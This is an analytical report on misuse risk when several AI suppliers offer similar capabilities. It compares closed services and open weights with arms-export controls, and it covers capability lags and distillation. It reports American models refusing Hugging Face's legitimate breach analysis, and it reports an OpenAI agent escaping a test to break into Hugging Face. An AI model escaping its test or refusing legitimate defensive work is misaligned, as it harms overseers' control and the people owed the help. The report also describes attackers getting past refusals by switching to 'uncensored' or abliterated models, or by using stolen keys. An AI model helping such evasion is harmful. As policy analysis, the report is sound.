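# Misuse risk when several suppliers offer the same AI capability without coordination

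## What it means for several suppliers to offer the same AI capability

Several companies and research groups now offer AI models of similar ability. Each decides for itself who may use its models and which requests to refuse, so someone turned away by one can try another. How well one supplier's caution protects the public therefore depends partly on what the others allow.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of logs that attackers left behind while using AI, describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who was probably trying to steal cryptocurrency. The attacker set up an AI agent, a model that works through a series of steps with little supervision, to look for weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the model refused, the attacker spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work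 quickly. The agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records from at least one application, and it prepared a withdrawal. Judging by the logs, the refusal did little more than delay the attacker.

The benefit of switching suppliers is not always so clear. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a hacker used Anthropic's Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and turned to OpenAI's ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems. The security firm Gambit says ChatGPT gave advice on moving through the victims' networks, but OpenAI says its tools refused.

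Not everyone who switches suppliers is an attacker. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, wanted to analyse data from a break-in to its own systems. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, leading American models declined because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. The term *displacement* covers only attackers who go to another supplier after a refusal or a ban.

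A *supplier* is anyone who makes an AI capability available to others by selling access, hosting a model or publishing it. The supplier need not have built the model. A cloud company that rents out someone else's model is a supplier, and so is a hobbyist who alters a published model and uploads the result.

A supplier's control over a model depends mostly on whether it releases the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Users reach a *closed model* only through a service its owner controls. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an *open-weight model*. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that most are released without the training code or data that term implies.

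*Misuse* means using a model to cause harm on purpose. The break-in at Hugging Face was not misuse in this sense, because it was carried out by an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test, and no human attacker had sent it. A *safeguard* is a measure that makes misuse harder, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, or banning accounts.

### Forms of supply, and the control each one leaves

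*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes access to models as a spectrum, with the critical boundary where weights become public. The table lists forms of supply from most to least controllable.

| Form of supply | What the supplier can still see | What it can still change | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff's use | Everything | Everything, unless a thief has a copy |
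| Vetted users | Who the users are and what they ask | The model, its safeguards and each user's permissions | Any user's access |
| Public service | Requests and account activity; identities only as far as it checks them | The model and its safeguards, for everyone at once | Accounts, features or the whole model |
| Resale through a cloud company | What the reseller records and passes on | The model, if the reseller must take updates | The reseller's supply; single customers only with the reseller's help |
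| Downloadable weights | Public copies and public reports | Later versions only | Its own download page, but no existing copy |

A model that its developer uses only internally barely counts as supply, but every released model starts this way. The main weakness of internal use is that the model's weights could be stolen. Stolen weights would carry much the same risks as published ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that they would probably come from a more capable model and be held by someone with no reputation or business to protect. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

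*Trusted access* means giving vetted users abilities that the public does not get. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its own trusted access programme after the break-in. A supplier that limits access this way knows its users and can cut any of them off, though it cannot take back what they have already learned or made. The users also become targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who stole access keys from an AI vendor's test environment and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

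A public service gives up most of the vetting but keeps the other controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists them: the host can monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A company that only publishes weights has no accounts to study. A host can also repair or withdraw a model for all its users at once, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes, citing OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

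Still, a supplier can see a request without knowing who sent it. Software usually reaches a hosted model with a key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer, and criminals steal these keys. Anthropic describes attackers who used one victim's key for about three weeks, and a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. To the supplier, such traffic appears to come from the key's rightful owner. A ban also comes only after the supplier detects misuse, which may be after the harm is done.

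Resale puts another company between the supplier and the user. In the blog post *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, a security professional whom Anthropic had banned (wrongly, by his account) describes finding that he could still use Claude through OpenRouter, a legitimate service that sells access to many companies' models. This is one person's experience, but it shows that banning someone's account with one seller may not stop them from using the same model through another. Criminal resellers add to the problem by selling access through stolen keys.

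Cloud companies also host open-weight models. The host may then have most of the powers in the table's "public service" row, while the developer who published the weights has none of them over that service. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's release from practical access to it. They observe that a host can monitor, slow or block users of a remote service, but nobody can do so reliably when people run the model on their own machines.

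Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The new holder can retrain it, remove its safeguards, connect it to other tools and pass it on. Hosting sites can delete the model, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined user needs only one saved copy. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but it deters only people who care about being caught, and the developer cannot see what users do with their copies.

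Not everyone can run a large model whose weights have been published, because the hardware is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that the processors needed to run one such model, DeepSeek v3, at home would cost at least $256,000, though users can rent machines instead, and small models derived from a large one can run on a personal computer. Removing a model's safeguards also takes skill, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can do it once and republish the result for ordinary users. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model whose refusals someone has removed.

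The origin of the framework by Tse and colleagues matters when interpreting it, because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes frontier weights itself. Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in several of these forms. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its own service, and finally published the full weights. A supplier can stop at any of these stages, but it cannot reverse the release of full weights.

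### What "uncoordinated" can mean

People use the word for at least three different situations.

Suppliers may *decide independently*, with no agreement about what to hold back. Their decisions can still match for a while. Anthropic and Z.AI both initially limited access to their models, Mythos and GLM-5.3, to selected partners because of what the models could do. Their decisions diverged later, when Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights.

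Suppliers may also *apply different safeguards* to models that are equally easy to get. In The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, Charles Li of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 calls DeepSeek's models relatively powerful "with very low cyber guardrails" and says Western models take much more effort to bypass. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI and its regulation, found large differences in safety practice between developers and between jurisdictions, and no common standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. Even the stricter suppliers' safeguards may offer limited protection, since Cisco Talos found that most of the attackers in its logs got the models they used to comply without any sophisticated technique.

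Finally, suppliers may *not tell one another about bad customers*, so one company may not recognize someone another has banned. Anthropic says it does share intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. But an attacker can spread work over several models, leaving each supplier able to see only part of it. The political hacker with the stolen keys did this when his agents checked findings from different models. With downloaded weights, there is no customer record to share.

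These situations call for different remedies. A shared list of banned customers doesn't stop a supplier from fulfilling a request it considers acceptable, nor do identical safeguards keep a customer from coming back under a new name. Even if two companies exchanged every warning they have, one could still publish what the other withholds.

### When two models offer "the same capability"

Leaderboards rank models by overall score, which is the wrong comparison for misuse. Two models offer the same capability, for a given harmful task, when either of them is good enough to do it. Suppose the task *t* needs a level of ability *r(t)*, and models A and B reach the levels *a(t)* and *b(t)*. The capability is the same for that task if

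*a(t)* ≥ *r(t)* and *b(t)* ≥ *r(t)*,

however far apart *a(t)* and *b(t)* may be. A's lead may make the work faster or cheaper. It does not make A necessary.

The hackers TeamT5 follows seem to reason this way. They know of Chinese models stronger than DeepSeek's, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but the researchers had yet to record an incident with Kimi K3, which they believe costs attackers too much to run. DeepSeek is good enough, cheap and lightly guarded. *Open-weight models*, an index of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gives a more technical example. GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models in cyber ability by six to seven months, but that was enough for one task in Epoch's tests. It took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000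 each.

Whether a model is "good enough" depends on the user's skill, because an expert can fill gaps that would stop a beginner. Cisco Talos found that attackers' own skill largely decided what they achieved with AI. Two models may therefore be interchangeable for a professional team but not for a novice. The required level also depends on the scale of the task, since a model that can write one convincing fraudulent message may be unable to run a campaign of ten thousand. For open-weight models, the relevant capability level is the one a capable user can reach after modifying the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing this worst case rather than the model as released, since users may remove its original refusals first.

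Suppliers can offer the same capability without giving users the same access to it. A closed model may be able to do a harmful task but refuse, while a weaker model does it on request. Displacement is worth an attacker's effort when both models can do the task but their safeguards differ.

### The main suppliers at the end of 2026

The strongest closed models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Chinese companies lead in open weights, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 series, DeepSeek's V4 series and Alibaba's Qwen models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* also names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, the models of the French company Mistral, and Falcon. OpenAI has also published open weights, under the name gpt-oss, so "closed" and "open" describe models better than they describe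 companies. Other suppliers include hosts and resellers such as Hugging Face and OpenRouter, people who republish models without their safeguards, and criminals who sell stolen access to closed models.

### The questions behind a release decision

People disagree about whether any of these suppliers should release a given model, most sharply when the weights would be open. Someone who has to make or judge that decision can break it into easier questions and answer them in order. Arms supply is a useful starting point because a government approves each transfer, sets conditions and can later withhold support.

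1. Which of the controls that governments have over arms does an AI supplier also have, and which does it lack?
2. Who else can supply the capability, and how soon?
3. How likely is it that at least one of them will release it?
4. How much misuse would one more release add to what attackers can already do? This addition is the release's *marginal risk*.
5. Could the release make conflict between states or armed groups more likely, or worse?
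6. Given those answers, what kind of access should the supplier offer, and to whom?
7. Can competing suppliers agree on limits, and keep to them when a rival does not?
8. What could government export licences add where such agreements fail?
9. How good is the evidence behind each answer, and what would settle the points still in doubt?

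## How governments control the supply of arms, and which of those controls AI supply lacks

A government that exports weapons usually decides who may buy them, attaches conditions to the sale, checks on the weapons afterwards and keeps some leverage over the buyer. The United States is the most convenient example because it supplies more arms than any other country and publishes both its rules and its auditors' criticisms of them.

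American weapons go abroad by two main routes. In a *government-to-government sale*, formally a Foreign Military Sale, the US government sells a foreign government weapons that it takes from its own stocks or buys from the manufacturer. In a *licensed commercial sale*, the manufacturer deals with the buyer directly but needs a licence from the State Department. Commercial authorisations came to $226.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). That figure counts what companies had permission to sell, so deliveries may be smaller. The service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) puts government-to-government sales at $117.9 billion in fiscal year 2024, including arms that American aid paid for.

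Companies cannot always choose the commercial route. The Defense Security Cooperation University's *A Comparison of Foreign Military Sales and Direct Commercial Sales* gives several reasons for requiring a government sale, including legal restrictions, military policy and the safety of US forces who will operate alongside the buyer.

### From request to delivery

Before the United States sells a government portable anti-aircraft missiles, which one person can carry and hide, the President must have designated that country as eligible. This excludes few buyers, since the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Foreign Military Sales FAQ* counts some 189 participating countries and international organisations. The State Department does the main screening when it considers each sale.

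The buyer sends a letter of request, often after talks with American officials about training, financing and which secrets the missiles contain. Embassy staff assess whether the buyer can use the missiles as intended and protect the technology. The Defense Department decides whether it can release that technology. If the sale meets criteria set in law, Congress receives notice and has a fixed period to try to block the sale by legislation. The buyer gets a formal letter of offer only after these steps, and orders start once it has signed and paid a deposit.

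An *end-user certificate* is a document in which a buyer states who will use the goods and for what, and usually promises not to pass them on. In a government-to-government sale, the signed letter contains these promises. According to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the Pentagon's sales manual, the buyer must use the weapons only for their intended purpose, guard them about as well as the United States would, and let American officials inspect them. The buyer also needs written American consent before a *re-transfer*, which means giving the weapons to anyone outside its own government.

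Portable missiles would probably face stricter conditions than most goods. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) reserves enhanced monitoring for weapons that terrorists could easily carry and conceal, or whose loss would expose critical technology or secure communications. Inspectors must normally certify the buyer's storage site before delivery, and officials then count the weapons by serial number every year.

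On the commercial route, the manufacturer registers with the State Department, works out which control list covers its product and applies for a licence. State's regional and specialist offices consider foreign policy, while the Defense Department looks at the technology. The State Department then approves the application, approves it with conditions, returns it if it is faulty, or denies it. A licence normally lasts four years, and the government can suspend or revoke it. For more sensitive equipment, the foreign buyer and end user sign a separate certificate of use and non-transfer.

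Some transfers do not need this individual review. Exemptions cover certain trade with Canada, Britain and Australia, and a single long-term authorisation can replace case-by-case licences in a joint programme such as the F-35 fighter. In those cases the government vets the relationship instead of each shipment, much as an AI company vets a customer before granting trusted access.

### The legal test for refusing a sale

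American law leaves the executive wide discretion over which arms sales to refuse. The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) sets a minimum standard for the states that have joined. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Russia never signed.

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty bans some transfers outright. A state may not authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or another of its treaty obligations. It also may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or specified war crimes.

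If Article 6 doesn't prohibit the export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether they could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. The state must also consider measures that might reduce those risks, such as programmes agreed with the buyer. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export. Article 11 adds a duty to assess the risk of *diversion*, in which weapons reach users or are put to uses that the exporter never approved.

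The treaty does not define "overriding", and each exporter judges its own case. If a state learns something alarming after giving permission, the treaty only encourages it to reconsider. Whether arms transfers make wars more likely is a separate, disputed question that the treaty leaves to the exporter.

Even so, the test has a useful structure, because it covers a named recipient and a likely use before delivery. A company could ask nearly the same questions when deciding whether to give a customer access to a restricted model. But before publishing a model's weights, it has to consider everyone who might download them, and it cannot agree on precautions with most of those people.

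### Checks after delivery

The State Department checks commercial arms sales through a programme called Blue Lantern. Officials verify some buyers before a licence is issued, and embassy staff may later visit sites, inspect documents and question the people who received the goods. In fiscal year 2025, according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials began checks on more than 390 authorisations or applications in 82 countries. Of the roughly 350 cases they closed, 27 per cent ended unfavourably, down from more than a third the year before. The most common reason was that someone refused to cooperate.

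These percentages can't be read as the share of all exports that are diverted, because officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help decide what to check, which makes suspicious deals more likely to be selected. An unfavourable finding can also mean only that nobody could confirm an order. It is more troubling that officials make so few checks relative to the size of the trade.

The Defense Department monitors weapons sold government-to-government through a programme called Golden Sentry. Officials posted abroad make at least one routine check each quarter, usually during other work, and count sensitive weapons every year. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, found serious gaps in the follow-up on possible violations. By February 2025 the Pentagon's tracker listed 158 of them. Since 2019 the State Department had reported three violations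 to Congress, and for more than 150 other incidents it could not produce a record of deciding whether it had to report them.

Some of the neglected incidents were serious. The tracker recorded that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, and included its serial number, but the responsible official told the auditors that he had not investigated. Another official could not remember an alleged transfer of a military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, although the case was still open after five years. GAO examined 12 incidents closely and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new sales to the countries involved while the incidents were under investigation. These cases show that an open investigation doesn't necessarily stop new sales, but the auditors chose them for variety, so they don't show how often this happens.

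GAO concluded in 2022 that Golden Sentry's checks were not designed to detect the use of weapons for unauthorised purposes. An inspector who counts missiles in a store cannot see how a unit later uses them in battle.

Monitoring improves with more effort. The Intercept (2025) reports that early Pentagon reviews found poor tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, and later ones found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded enhanced checks. The war still keeps inspectors away from some sites, and since 2022 the rules have let partners in hostile areas count their own weapons and report the results.

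### Spare parts, ammunition and training

The seller of a fighter jet can withhold the parts, munitions, repairs and trained crews the jet needs, whereas a rifle works for years without help from its maker. American sales contracts include standing orders for spares and repairs as well as long-term supply arrangements, so the relationship continues after the aircraft arrive.

The law uses this dependence to deter buyers from breaking their promises. If the President or Congress finds a substantial violation, the buyer loses eligibility for further transfers until the President determines that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it will not recur. Governments also use milder measures. In one case described by GAO, the State Department paused security assistance after an unauthorised transfer and moved millions of dollars elsewhere.

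Iran shows the power and limits of cutting off military supplies. The Shah's government bought American F-14 fighters in the 1970s, and after the 1979 revolution Washington stopped supplying parts. Iran had to strip some jets for parts to keep others flying. Yet it kept part of the fleet in service for decades with smuggled and home-made parts, and in 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration itself secretly sold Iran missiles and spares in the Iran-Contra affair.

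Cutting off a buyer can also send it to another supplier. When India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, the United States stopped supplying arms to both. Pakistan, which relied more on American arms, turned to China. Like refusing the original sale, withholding support therefore works best when no rival will step in.

### How supplying states coordinate

In 1949, the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Exceptions to the embargo needed unanimous consent, so any member could block another's sale. CoCom closed in 1994, and no export control group operating today gives its members a veto over each other's exports.

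The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, dates from 1985. It grew out of a UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war, which found that several Western states had supplied some of the chemicals and equipment (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional arms and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its aims, set out in its *Initial Elements* (1996), are openness and responsibility in the trade, to prevent destabilising build-ups of weapons.

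Members of these groups keep common lists of controlled goods and tell one another when they refuse a buyer. The groups differ mainly in what a member must do when a buyer refused by another member applies to it instead. Supplying that buyer is called *undercutting*.

| Group | Goods | Rule when another member has refused the sale |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–1994) | Strategic goods for communist states | Any member could block an exception to the embargo |
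| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear and related dual-use goods | Consult the member that refused before approving |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological goods | Consult the member that refused before approving |
| MTCR | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Consult the member that refused before approving |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | May approve, but must notify the other members afterwards |

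The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) sets out a *no-undercut rule*. Suppose one member refuses to let a company export a toxic chemical to a certain factory, and tells the other members through a confidential notification system. If the factory then orders the same chemical from a second member's company, the second government may grant a licence only after consulting the first. The rule covers "essentially identical" orders, which for equipment means orders with the same or similar specifications and the same recipient.

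This still leaves gaps. The second government may approve the sale after the talks. The duty lapses when the original refusal expires or the first government withdraws it. A buyer may also escape notice by ordering through another company. The rule doesn't cover refusals under *catch-all controls*, which let a government block unlisted goods because of how the buyer may use them, but many governments take such refusals into account in practice, according to the *Missile Technology FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American office that licenses dual-use exports.

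Wassenaar's rule is weaker. One member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse, according to a copy of its terms published by EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank. A member that approves an essentially identical deal within three years of the refusal must tell the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, so the goods may have left before the others hear of the deal. Members also voluntarily exchange information every six months about deliveries of major weapons to non-members, according to the article *Wassenaar Arrangement* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

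None of the current groups can force a member to comply. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding, with no legal obligations and no system of verification. Its 35 members, including Russia, make decisions by consensus. Brockmann writes that the groups to which Russia belongs have become increasingly bogged down since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, still agrees changes to its lists more consistently than the others, but it has had no major reform in ten years and rarely meets more than twice a year. That pace would be slow for AI, where an open-weight model may trail the best closed ones by only months.

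The only export the missile rules prohibit absolutely is production facilities for the largest missiles, because a buyer with a factory no longer needs the seller. This reasoning applies well to AI, since published weights are both the product and the means of making more copies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) requires consent before a buyer passes on the goods "or any replica thereof", but it exempts software that is already available without restrictions on sharing it.

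### Smugglers, rival exporters and the pull of the market

The export rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not stop A. Q. Khan from selling uranium enrichment technology. In the 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and led its enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold the technology abroad, eventually supplying Iran, Libya and North Korea. A workshop in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and companies in Dubai handled shipments. Pakistan, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates did not belong to the group. Other partners operated from European member countries, where a single order for pumps or metal tubes could look innocent.

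The network collapsed after October 2003, when officials diverted the ship *BBC China* and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February. Authorities could seize the equipment, but the network had also sold drawings for a nuclear weapon, and investigators later found electronic weapon designs on computers belonging to its Swiss members. Nobody could be sure that investigators had found every copy. Of all the failures in arms control, this one most resembles the problem of published model weights.

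Governments have also undermined the controls themselves. China sold weapons to both Iran and Iraq during their war, and the United States gave Iraq intelligence while secretly selling missiles to Iran. Companies also got around CoCom's veto. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway obtained export licences by misdescribing their equipment, and supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers.

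Commercial rivalry makes such sales more tempting. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argues that nuclear technology spreads more easily when many suppliers compete without a cartel to restrain them, because buyers can play one off against another. The great powers can limit this competition, and she expects them to do so best when one power dominates and worst when several are fierce rivals. Her argument also explains why there are nine nuclear-armed states rather than the 25 or more that some people once predicted.

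Paul Levine, Somnath Sen and Ron Smith treat the wider arms trade formally in *A Model of the Arms Market* (1994). In their model, suppliers weigh the income from sales against the damage to their own security from what buyers do later. A much simpler calculation shows why competition matters. Let *p* be a supplier's profit from a sale, *d* the damage it would suffer if the buyer got the weapon, and *q* the chance that a rival would fill the order after a refusal. Refusing costs *p* and prevents the damage only if no rival steps in, so a purely self-interested supplier sells when

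*p* > (1 − *q*)*d*.

A lone supplier refuses a sale that would earn it a profit of 10 but cause damage of 40. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will sell, refusing prevents an expected loss of only 8, so it sells. Every supplier may reason this way even though all of them would be better off if nobody sold. A no-undercut rule helps by lowering *q*, the chance that a rival will sell. The calculation overstates the case for selling, because it treats the rival's weapon as being as good, as cheap and available as soon as the seller's own.

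The United States recently loosened its reading of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) so that it could export more advanced drones, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. One stated reason was that China, which is outside the MTCR, was already spreading them. Critics replied that the change gave others more ways around the rules. Governments that license arms exports also have an interest in selling arms. The Congressional Research Service notes that an executive order of February 2026 made building up industrial capacity an organising principle of American arms transfer policy.

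### Commercial spyware

Spyware falls between weapons and AI models. It is software sold by private companies, and in some countries each sale needs a state licence. The best-known product, Pegasus, can take over a phone and read its messages. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus and sells it to government agencies under licences from Israel's defence ministry.

The licences did not prevent abuse. In 2021 a group of news organisations working with Amnesty International reported that NSO's customers had used Pegasus against journalists and activists. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist that November. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Israel had used the licences to win diplomatic favours, which may help explain why a state would approve a questionable customer.

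NSO had more technical control over its product than most arms makers. According to documents unsealed in 2024 in a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp, customers entered a target's phone number and NSO's system did everything else. The company had cut off ten customers for abuse, whereas an arms exporter cannot disable a rifle it has sold. But NSO also said that it did not routinely see whom its customers were targeting, so it could act only after a complaint or a news report. The ability to cut off customers does little to prevent misuse if the supplier does not monitor them or would rather keep their business.

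In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of files from the Italian firm Hacking Team, including the source code of its spyware and methods of attack that software makers did not yet know about. Criminals were using one of those methods within days. Wassenaar's members had added intrusion software to their control lists in 2013, and Italy withdrew the company's general export licence in 2016, but neither measure had any effect on the published copies.

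### Arms, closed services and open weights compared

A company that hosts a closed model can watch its customers more closely than any arms exporter can. It can examine each request as it arrives, while Golden Sentry's inspectors may see a missile once a year. The host can often tell from a request something about its purpose, which inspectors can't learn by counting serial numbers. The host can also end access within minutes, whereas a shortage of spare parts may take years to ground an air force.

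Arms exporters know their customers better than AI companies do. Their buyers are mostly governments, which have addresses, embassies and something to lose, while an AI company may know only a customer's payment card or API key. AI companies also make most of their decisions without government approval and are directly exposed to commercial pressure. But the American audits suggest that more information is not enough by itself, since officials had a missile's serial number and still did not investigate.

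A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these controls. Copying a model does not leave a gap in anyone's inventory the way stealing a missile does. A copied model also needs nothing more from its publisher, whereas weapons wear out and run short of ammunition.

| Control | Arms | Closed AI service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government, by selling or licensing | The company, usually without state approval | The publisher once, then anyone with a copy |
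| Vetting | Buyer, end user and often intermediaries | From a payment check to full vetting for trusted access | At most, a check on the first people to download |
| Conditions on use | Written promises, with legal penalties | Terms of use, backed by refusals, filters and bans | A licence text; users can remove refusals |
| Re-transfer | Needs the supplier's consent, though smuggling occurs | Users can share or resell access until the company closes the account | Anyone can copy the model without leaving a record |
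| Monitoring | Site visits and inventories; little view of actual use | Requests and account activity as they happen | Public reports only |
| Later leverage | Parts, ammunition, training and future sales | Continued access, which the company can end at once | Future versions, which existing copies do not need |
| Recall | Difficult and rare | Can withdraw the model, but not what it has already produced | Impossible once others have copies |
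| Coordination | Supplier groups, notices of refusal and some duties to consult | Voluntary and partial sharing of warnings | Possible before release; afterwards there are no customers to report |

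## Finding out who else can supply a capability, and how soon

A supplier that withholds a dangerous capability delays access to it at least until another supplier can offer it. To estimate that delay, an assessor defines the harmful task, lists the suppliers whose models might manage it, tests those models on the same tasks and records when each reaches the required level. The *capability lag* is the time between one supplier reaching that level and another reaching it. The second supplier may keep its model private, so the lag gives only the earliest date at which a developer working at that pace could offer the capability.

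### Defining the task and listing the suppliers

"Cyberattack" is too broad to test. A usable definition specifies the target, the starting point, the amount of human help, the budget and how often the model must succeed. One example is taking over a small, poorly defended company network from one compromised computer, with no human help, for under $100, in at least one attempt out of ten.

The date when a second supplier matches a capability can shift by months depending on the success rate required. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which takes an attacker 32 steps to take over. No model had completed it before Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview did so in three of ten runs. In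 July, UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does similar testing for the US government, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had succeeded once in ten runs, while the best closed models had managed six or seven. An open-weight developer had therefore caught up in about three months for an attacker who can tolerate nine failures, but not yet for one who needs a reliable tool.

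The list of suppliers should include closed competitors. Within about a month of Mythos Preview's unveiling, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same network in two of ten runs, so Anthropic was the only supplier at that level for just a few weeks.

Companies slightly below the required level also belong on the list, because they can move up quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and those two months of work were enough to change which suppliers mattered. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage of training that sharpens a model's skills.

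### Four ways a new supplier appears

The most visible way for another supplier to gain a capability is to develop it independently. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's skill and long experience as the simplest explanation for the company's progress, since the first GLM model dates from March 2021. Developers like this usually leave a record that an assessor can follow, such as earlier models and technical reports.

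Suppliers can also hold back one capability while improving the rest. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own cyber test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the restrictions. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the growth in cyber ability but did not stop it.

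*Distillation* means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model on the answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch, but the developer needs access to the stronger model. Limiting a model to vetted users therefore makes both distillation and direct misuse harder.

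On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The practice is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. In the same Reuters article, an unnamed US official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

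Test results can't settle how much of the recent catching up came from distillation. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's cyber scores fit an allegation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had distilled from Anthropic, but a developer that trained less on cyber tasks might get the same scores. The answer matters for forecasts because blocking distillation would lengthen future lags considerably if it explains most of the catching up, and less if it is one factor among several.

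Someone who gets a model through a *leak or theft* doesn't have to develop anything. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Past lags can't be used to estimate how soon a capability will spread this way, because whoever holds the leaked or stolen weights has the same model as its owner.

When another developer publishes a model's weights, many others can supply its capabilities. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed reports that it has since done so, under a licence that lets others modify and distribute the model. GLM-5.3's gains came from further training on GLM-5.2's base, so another well-funded group might have achieved something similar starting from GLM-5.2's public weights. An assessor who counts only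 companies able to build a model from scratch will miss such groups.

### The UK measurement of July 2026

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test to compare two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

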